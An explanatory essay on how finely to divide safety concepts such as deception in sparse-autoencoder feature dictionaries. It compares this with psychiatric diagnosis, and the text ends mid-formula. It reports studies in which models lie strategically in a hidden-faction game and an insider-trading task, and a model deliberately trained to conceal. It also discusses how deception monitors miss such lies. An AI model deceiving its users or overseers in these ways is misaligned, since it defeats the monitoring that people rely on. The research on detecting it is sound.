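# How Finely to Divide Safety Concepts in Learned Feature Dictionaries: Evidence from Language Models and from Psychiatric Diagnosis

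## Feature dictionaries, and the ways a concept can be divided

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. One common tool for studying large language models is the feature dictionary, a list of thousands or millions of learned units, called latents, that each become active on certain kinds of text. People search the dictionary for latents that match a concept, meaning a human label for a kind of behaviour or state, such as "deception" or "sycophancy" (telling people what they want to hear). Anthropic experimented with such latents when it assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 behaved as intended.

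Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for "deception" and finds a dozen latents, including one labeled as betrayal, another as false statements in politics, and another as secrecy. The auditor could monitor one latent, monitor all of them separately, add them into a single score, or decide that "deception" was the wrong thing to search for. This is a choice about granularity, or how finely to divide a concept. A very broad monitor may flag every spy novel, while a very narrow one may miss an unfamiliar kind of lie.

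In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search of Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, using words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They examined transcripts of a game in which a model secretly leads one faction and has the best chance of winning if it lies when the other players demand to know its side. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The team had no budget for computing and ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, so this is a pilot result, but it shows that a matching label is not enough to decide which latents to monitor.

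The way latents are labeled may cause part of the trouble. In large dictionaries, a language model usually writes each label after reading the passages on which the latent is most active. A latent can therefore be labeled "deception" because it responds to stories about liars. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

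### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one axis per number, and a direction is a vector in that space. Many interpretability methods are based on the assumption that a model represents a meaningful property as a direction, so that an activation further along the direction has more of the property. A property that the model itself represents or uses in this way is a feature. Latents are meant to correspond to features, but a given latent may not.

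A probe is the simplest way to look for a concept in a model. To build one for deception, for instance, a researcher collects replies labeled honest or deceptive, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is typically a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in activation space.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC (or AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how common the behaviour is, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a detector with a high AUROC can still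 raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 10 replies in 10,000 are deceptive, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will raise about 109 alarms, of which nine are real.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Steering tests whether it does. A researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model is producing text, or holds a latent at a fixed value, and looks for a change in behaviour. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to "forget" a word, which its architecture does not allow, and the model replied that it had done so. When they held a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas at twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. A keyword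 search for "deception" would have missed both latents, because neither has the word in its label. By contrast, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 latents that a search did find in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and in nearly every case the model kept lying or its output became incoherent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds one direction for a concept that somebody has already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of many directions and needs no labelled examples. The usual argument for using SAEs starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. If this is right, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated features, and researchers need a way to separate them.

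The SAE is itself a small network with two parts. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned direction and bᵢ a learned offset. Negative results become zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the latents' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its latent's value, plus a constant c:

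x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

The number of latents, m, is normally much larger than the number of dimensions of x. Training adjusts the directions and offsets so as to minimise a loss, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The term after it is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Templeton and colleagues used this version; other designs enforce sparsity differently. The loss does not measure whether a latent corresponds to a human concept or to a feature that the model uses.

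Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, which makes the result readable. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

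The sparsity penalty also affects where the divisions fall. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can reconstruct a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" together, while a dictionary of nine can have a separate latent for each coloured shape. Training favours the nine when there is room for them, because they incur a smaller penalty. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has length 1, activating both adds 2 to the penalty, whereas a single latent pointing at "blue square" adds √2, about 1.41, for the same reconstruction. The larger dictionary then contains finer units even though the network represents only colours and shapes. An auditor who finds a separate latent for "political lies"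 therefore cannot tell from its existence alone whether the model treats political lies as something distinct.

Dictionaries take less labour to use than probes. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a dictionary is trained once, and a few well-chosen prompts are then usually enough to find relevant latents, while each new probe may need its own dataset. It is doubtful that dictionaries also improve detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lie detectors trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B with detectors trained on SAE latents at one layer, and finds that the latent-based detectors perform equally well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a setting that put the model under pressure to do harm, where latents improved some of the scores.

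Researchers have also begun to question whether the dictionary is the right unit of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood as they are. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has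 moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely, towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. Changing tools does not remove the granularity problem, because someone who monitors neurons or gathers examples for a probe still has to decide whether to treat deception as one concept or several.

### Four possible answers

Sometimes a concept corresponds to a single latent. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Someone who wanted to know when the model was processing the bridge could reasonably look at that latent alone.

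One concept name can also cover several units. When the same team looked at sycophancy, they found one latent for "yeah, me too" expressions of empathy, another for fawning praise and another for sarcastic praise. Monitoring only the fawning-praise latent would miss the expressions of agreement. But the number of latents is not necessarily the number of parts in a concept. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post about a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to deceive, reports 43 latents whose activity differed reliably between concealing and confessing replies, but some of them reflected linguistic patterns that predated the deceptive training. DeLeeuw and colleagues met a similar difficulty in a simulated trading task. The latents that best separated replies that went along with insider trading from refusals had labels such as "financial trading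 transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Those labels fit the presence of a trade in the reply at least as well as they fit dishonesty.

A concept may also be a dimension, which cases have more or less of, with no natural boundary. Praise, for example, ranges from "nice idea" to grovelling, with no obvious point where it stops being courtesy. Even a single latent can carry graded information. Templeton and colleagues note that their latents for bias respond most strongly to racist screeds, and that weaker activity corresponds, at least in some cases, to subtler discrimination. To monitor a dimension, an auditor has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on how harmful a false alarm and a miss would each be.

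The remaining possibility is a hierarchy, with narrower units beneath a broad one. The 1-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for monuments and popular tourist attractions, and the 34-million-latent dictionary has one for the Golden Gate Bridge. An auditor might hope to monitor the broad latent and check the narrow ones when it activates. Two known effects complicate this. In splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a smaller dictionary. In absorption, a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers instead.

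### Psychiatry's version of the question

Psychiatrists have argued about the same four possibilities for over a century. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin long held that dementia praecox (roughly, what is now schizophrenia) and manic-depressive insanity were distinct brain diseases, but he later adopted an essentially dimensional view. Interpretability researchers study latents rather than patients, and the two fields rarely cite each other. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from psychiatric evidence, which was not collected to study language models.

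Two manuals dominate psychiatric classification. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which covers mental disorders only. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine and has a chapter on mental disorders. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (Dalal and Sivakumar, 2009) reports that, at that time, clinicians around the world most often used the ICD and countries had to report health statistics in its categories, while researchers mostly used the DSM.

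Both manuals have traditionally been categorical, meaning that a patient either has a disorder or does not. Often, a patient qualifies for a diagnosis by meeting a given number of criteria from a list, whichever criteria they happen to be. Dalal and Sivakumar point out that two siblings can both have a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia and yet present quite different clinical pictures. Similarly, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any three of twelve deception latents were active would raise the same alarm for different combinations of latents.

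A dimensional scheme instead gives each patient a score. The standard comparison is with blood pressure, which varies continuously across the population, so doctors have to set the threshold for hypertension on practical grounds. Scores avoid arguments about borderline cases. They also ease the problem of comorbidity, in which one patient qualifies for several supposedly separate disorders. This happens far more often than expected by chance. But clinicians make yes-or-no decisions about treatment, and most of what they know about prognosis and drugs is organized by diagnostic category.

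### Reliability, validity and usefulness

Psychiatrists choose between such schemes by comparing their reliability (how well independent users agree), validity (how well the scheme matches reality) and utility (how much it helps). *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) distinguishes these three criteria.

Reliability is the degree to which independent raters give the same answer. It was the main concern of DSM-III (1980). The task force for that edition replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria and, as *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* recounts, left validation for later. For feature dictionaries, the corresponding test is whether separate training runs produce the same latents.

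Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability when a condition is rare, because two raters who seldom make the diagnosis will agree on most patients whatever they do. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients, each diagnoses depression in 10 of them, and they agree on 88. If their diagnoses were independent, both would diagnose depression with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and neither would with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. It is low because the psychiatrists agree on few of the depression diagnoses. Four patients receive the diagnosis from both and 12 from only one, while the other 84 receive it from neither. Deception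 is presumably rare in most transcripts too, so two people who label transcripts for a probe could also reach 88% agreement while often disagreeing about which ones are deceptive.

Good agreement does not show that a category is real, because two raters can apply a bad definition consistently and two dictionaries can share an artefact of the same training method. *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) proposed the best-known procedure for testing whether a diagnosis is valid. It has five phases: clinical description, laboratory studies, delimitation from other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. The last two test whether patients with the diagnosis have a similar course of illness and whether the disorder runs in their families, neither of which is part of the definition. Robins and Guze used such evidence to argue that "schizophrenia"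 with a good prognosis is a different illness from schizophrenia with a poor one, and not a mild form of it. They therefore based a decision about granularity on facts other than the symptoms. The nearest equivalent for two deception latents would be to show that steering them has different effects, or that they predict different behaviour in situations that were not used to choose them.

The American psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler expanded the list in 1980, and the DSM's current guidelines for proposing changes use a version of it. But as Rodríguez Puente describes, Kendler came to accept that different kinds of evidence can favour different definitions, and that someone then has to judge which kind matters more.

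Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, made the more basic objection that Robins and Guze had assumed disorders are discrete. Robins and Guze took a higher rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as a sign that it was a valid entity, but we would expect the same finding if the disorder shaded continuously into its neighbours. Kendell and Jablensky proposed testing for the boundary itself. A disorder defined by its symptoms should count as valid only if a "zone of rarity" surrounds it, meaning that intermediate cases exist but are uncommon. If the definition is biological, the disorder must have a clear qualitative difference, such as the gene for Huntington's disease. They concluded that most psychiatric diagnoses had not been shown to be valid by this standard, but added that much of the research needed to look for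 the boundaries had never been done.

*Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept of Bipolar Disorder* thus treats external evidence and natural boundaries as two separate routes to validation. For dictionaries it makes sense to use both and to allow for degrees, so that a division is valid to the extent that it matches real structure and predicts things it was not built from. Kendell and Jablensky, by contrast, hold that a category is either valid or not. Their test also needs care when applied to dictionaries, because an SAE's encoder turns every negative value into zero. This gives a latent a sharp edge between off and on even if the underlying activations vary smoothly, so an apparent zone of rarity could come from the SAE itself.

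The more influential half of their argument is about usefulness, or clinical utility. They consider a diagnosis useful if it provides nontrivial information about prognosis and likely response to treatment, or testable propositions about biological and social correlates. Most diagnoses do some of this, whether or not they have natural boundaries. Unlike validity, usefulness is a matter of degree and depends on who is using the diagnosis and for what. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer.

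Rival definitions of one disorder can therefore each be useful. Kendell and Jablensky observed that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia is particularly good for predicting outcome, while a broader "schizophrenia spectrum" is better for picking out a syndrome with high heritability. The DSM-IV definition predicts outcome partly because it already requires some chronicity, so its success is stronger evidence of usefulness than of validity. An auditor with a feature dictionary could likewise use a broad deception score to select transcripts for people to read, and narrower latents to work out what kind of deception they contain.

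## One model read through dictionaries of different sizes

If a large enough dictionary listed the features a model really uses, an auditor could look up how finely to divide "deception". Some early SAE researchers conjectured that dictionaries would reach this point as they grew. Leask and colleagues, whose coloured shapes example appears above, tested this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves out nothing necessary) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

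They trained eight SAEs on the same layer 8 activations from GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest dictionary had 768 latents, equal to the number of dimensions in the activations, and each subsequent dictionary was twice as large as the last, up to 98,304. They also used two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Each GPT-2 dictionary averaged 35 to 44 active latents per token, but the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest. The larger dictionaries might be more accurate because they capture information that the smaller ones miss, or they might divide the same information more finely.

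### Stitching two dictionaries together

To tell these explanations apart, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary into another, a procedure they call stitching. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they first calculated the cosine of the angle between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller one, then kept the highest value to identify its closest counterpart. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

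Leask and colleagues added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they call these "novel". Latents above 0.7, which they call "reconstruction latents", tended to increase the error because they duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary.

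A reconstruction latent can improve the smaller dictionary only if it replaces its counterparts there. The team linked any two latents, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.7, and swapped each connected group as a whole. If one old latent was linked to three new ones, the three replaced it. They added the novel latents and then swapped the groups, which turned the 768-latent dictionary into the 1,536-latent one, and repeated the process up to 12,288 latents. Both steps reduced the error on average.

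The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. In the 1,536-latent dictionary, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on inputs that activated this latent, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much on those inputs. So if an auditor searches a small dictionary for a concept and finds nothing, the model may still represent that concept.

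The threshold is a rule of thumb. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at how the error changed in each model. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as counterparts in Gemma but not in GPT-2.

### Splitting, composition and "Einstein"

Some reconstruction latents came from splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary with a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain characters. A larger dictionary instead had three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Other reconstruction latents had a high cosine similarity with several latents of the smaller dictionary. This suggests composition, meaning that the larger dictionary had combined those latents.

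The smaller dictionary has six latents for colours and shapes, and the larger has nine for coloured shapes. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" lies halfway between them and has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. That is just above the threshold, so stitching would link "blue square" to both. "Blue" would link to three coloured shapes, each of which would link to a different shape, and continuing along these links would connect all 15 latents in one group. "Blue" has split into three latents, each of which is also one of the latents that a shape has split into.

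A narrow latent can have two parents. A latent for "political lies", for instance, might belong under both "politics" and "lying". A larger dictionary is therefore not always the lower level of a hierarchy.

The cosine threshold can also miss a composed latent. Suppose the shapes also come in three sizes, and a dictionary has a latent for "big blue square". Its cosine with each of its three parts is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold would class it as novel although it contains no new information. Measuring reconstruction error helps avoid this mistake, because adding the latent to a dictionary that already has its parts would count them twice, increasing the error.

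Leask and colleagues looked for composition more directly with a "meta-SAE", which rewrites the decoder directions of another SAE, rather than activations, as sums of a few "meta-latents". They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the directions of their 49,152-latent dictionary, and it used an average of four meta-latents per direction. For a latent active on Albert Einstein, the meta-latents covered science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

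To check that such decompositions make sense, the team gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from that SAE, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. These results are good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something beyond the listed parts. The evidence is also purely geometric, so it does not show that GPT-2 itself assembles "Einstein" from "scientist" and "German".

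These results also don't rule out that the model has preferred units. The network in the coloured-shapes example has six such units, even though the larger dictionary misses them. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest that finding them would take a different method.

### Retraining the same dictionary

The latents can change with the random seed as well as with dictionary size. The seed is a setting that determines the random numbers training starts from, so two seeds can lead to different dictionaries. Comparing those dictionaries is the reliability test mentioned earlier.

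Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using decoder directions and once using encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The shared fraction was 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

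Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these "orphans" still had clear and accurate descriptions, so an auditor with one dictionary could miss an interpretable latent that another seed would have produced.

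Leask and colleagues had found far better agreement, with 94% of latents having a counterpart in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. Part of the difference probably comes from the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues used SAEs with a sparsity penalty, like the version described earlier, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent values for each token and set the rest to zero. When Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2, the SAEs with a penalty agreed more across seeds. Their test for a shared latent was also stricter, because it included the encoder.

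Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. They measured agreement as the average cosine over the best one-to-one matching, and TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored 0.80, higher than SAEs with a standard penalty. They had tuned each design for agreement, and their dictionaries were half the size of those Paulo and Belrose used for the same model. The standard SAEs also had more latents that were seldom active, which lowered their average. In the TopK dictionaries, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common ones 0.96. A latent for a safety concept such as deception is likely to be rare in ordinary text and so among the less reliable ones.

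A larger experiment explains some of the disagreement between seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. SAEs with a penalty were again more stable than TopK. In these SAEs, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

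The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Together, though, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise.

An artificial dataset with 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space shows how this can happen. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane they covered was partly reproducible. Many sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, and each seed produces a different one. If several deception latents behaved like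 this, an auditor would do better to monitor the region they cover than to rely on any one of them.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, but this is not a general rule. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at one layer of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia. Other researchers are trying to improve agreement by changing how dictionaries learn, as in *Beyond SAEs* (2026).

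Dictionaries can agree poorly even when there are definite features to find. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries of 160 latents on it. The dictionaries matched the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other less well, at 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could fit the same feature, and different seeds kept different ones. Good agreement does not prove validity, but it does rule out some artefacts. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still received descriptions that scored well, but hardly any were stable.

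### When two latents count as the same

Most of these percentages rest on comparing directions, which is only one way to decide whether two latents match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures. Decoder similarity is the cosine between the latents' directions. Activation similarity is high if the latents are active on the same inputs and in the same proportions. Causal similarity compares how removing each latent's contribution changes the model's output.

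The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the random seed. The team trained five dictionaries of 64 latents each on a tiny model that writes children's stories. At a threshold of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary by decoder similarity, but around 30% did by activation similarity.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can be at opposite extremes. If two latents point in the same direction, but one is active when a quantity is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together. Two latents can also have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

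Causal similarity depends on both activations and directions. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map J, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

Here dⱼ and dₖ are the latents' directions, and Jdⱼ and Jdₖ are their effects on the output. The map J can change the angle between two directions, so perpendicular directions can have the same effect, and nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the later layers discard their shared component and keep only the small part in which they differ.

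The formula also shows a limit of causal similarity as a guide to granularity. It measures whether one latent could replace another on the same inputs, so it misses latents that have the same effect on different inputs. Suppose one latent is active on lies about politics and another on lies about money, and both make the model more evasive. If they are never active on the same input, their causal similarity is zero, although an auditor might want to treat them as one unit.

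Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested image models by matching latents, by direction, between dictionaries trained from different seeds. Li removed a latent from the model, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random directions, so the passes were not due to chance.

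Li could predict nearly all of these outcomes from what the two latents add to the activations:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the latents' directions, ρ measures how closely their activations follow each other across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². The error can stay at or below 0.25 only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. A pair whose directions have a cosine of 0.7 would exceed that limit even if both latents were active in exactly the same places. If language models behave like the image models here, the usual threshold for a shared latent is too low to show that two latents are interchangeable.

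Any one-to-one matching handles splitting poorly, because it cannot match one broad latent to three narrower ones. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use a transport plan, which spreads each latent over several counterparts. They give each latent a mass proportional to its average squared activation. The plan moves mass from the latents of one dictionary to those of the other, favouring moves between similar latents, until each receiving latent has the mass it was assigned.

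Suppose the base64 latent splits into latents for letters, digits and encoded text, which account for 50%, 30% and 20% of its mass. If the three never overlap and all point in the original direction, the transport plan assigns them exactly these fractions of the original's mass. The activation similarity between the original latent and each part is the square root of that part's fraction, which gives 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A one-to-one match with a threshold of 0.7 would pair base64 with letters and leave the other two unmatched, while the transport plan keeps all three.

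The fractions are exact only when the plan covers just these four latents. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same mass, but the results can still be informative. In the dictionaries for children's stories, two latents from different seeds were both most active on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 99% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this was only 55% of the second latent's total. The first latent corresponds almost entirely to part of the second, which is a more useful description than calling them the same or different.

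### Choosing a dictionary size

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that works best for the task. Their tests support this advice. They used single latents to classify text, for example by language or by the sentiment of a product review, and the best dictionary size differed between datasets. In another test, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether the model's activations still carried the others. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

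This is close to Kendell and Jablensky's view that the usefulness of a diagnosis depends on who uses it and for what, although the parallel is an inference. An auditor applying it would compare dictionaries on labelled examples of the behaviour in question, and hold some examples back to check the final choice.

However, changing the dictionary size does not change the granularity of every concept equally. In artificial data, Song and colleagues found that the number of latents a group of features received grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that was twice as common received about 2.6 times as many latents. If real text behaves the same way, doubling a dictionary's size could divide punctuation and common phrases much more finely while adding few latents for deception.

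## General features with gaps, and graded quantities cut into pieces

Adding narrow latents to a dictionary can change how the broad ones behave. Through absorption, a latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate on a whole kind of deception, even though every text that does activate it fits the label.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and studied it with a much simpler concept, the first letter of a word. "Short" clearly begins with S, so it is an error if a "starts with S" latent does not activate on it. When a deception latent does not activate on an example, that might only reflect a different definition of deception.

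### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, keeping 20% of the words for testing. They then searched the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out.

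No dictionary matched the probes. In dictionaries with few active latents per token, the letter latents had high precision (most words that activated them began with the letter) but low recall (they missed many words that began with it). In dictionaries with many active latents per token, precision was low and recall was high.

One latent at layer 3 looks like a good detector for words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", which the S probe classifies correctly. Instead, a different latent activates, one that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

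To check that this contribution matters, the team removed latents one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they deleted the part of its direction that lay along the probe, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent that anyone would label "short" therefore also carried the information that the word begins with S.

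The team turned this into a general measure. They first identified each letter's main latents, allowing for more than one because a letter can split. One dictionary, for instance, has separate latents for capital and lowercase L. They then collected words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents, and estimated how much each remaining latent affected the model's answer. A word counted as absorbed if the most influential latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's, on the scale of the model's raw output scores. The measure is then

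absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out words on which the general latent still activates weakly and words for which several narrow latents together represent the letter information. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it produces its answer.

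Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, later measured absorption using the version of this test in SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. In ordinary dictionaries of 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate averaged 19%. The same type of dictionary had a rate of 15% on Llama 3 8B but less than 1% on Qwen3 8B. Rates also differed between letters, but rare letters such as Q, J and X were below 10%, so rarity does not by itself make a concept more prone to absorption. Because rates vary this much, an auditor would have to measure the rate for deception rather than assume one.

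### Why training creates the gaps

A constructed example shows why absorption happens. Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors, with g for deception and s for omission. Suppose a model represents an ordinary lie as g and a deceptive omission as g + s. If the dictionary has one latent along g and another along s, both have the value 1 on a deceptive omission, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

The dictionary can do better by pointing the narrow latent along (g + s)/√2, which also has length 1. This latent can reconstruct an omission alone if its value is √2:

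√2 × (g + s)/√2 = g + s

As with "blue square" in the earlier example, the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41, for the same reconstruction. For this to work, the general latent has to be silent on omissions but active on ordinary lies. Its encoder can achieve that by using the direction g − s:

ordinary lie: (g − s) · g = 1

omission: (g − s) · (g + s) = 1 − 1 = 0

The general latent now detects deception other than omission, but its decoder direction is still g. Someone reading only the texts that activate it would not see the exception.

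Absorption needs no extra latent in the dictionary, unlike "blue square". In this example, an omission never occurs without deception, so no latent has to represent s alone.

Jin and colleagues prove a more general lemma. Suppose the general feature has strength a, the specific feature has strength b, and the narrow latent takes over a fraction α of the general feature. The penalty is then

(1 − α)a + √((αa)² + b²)

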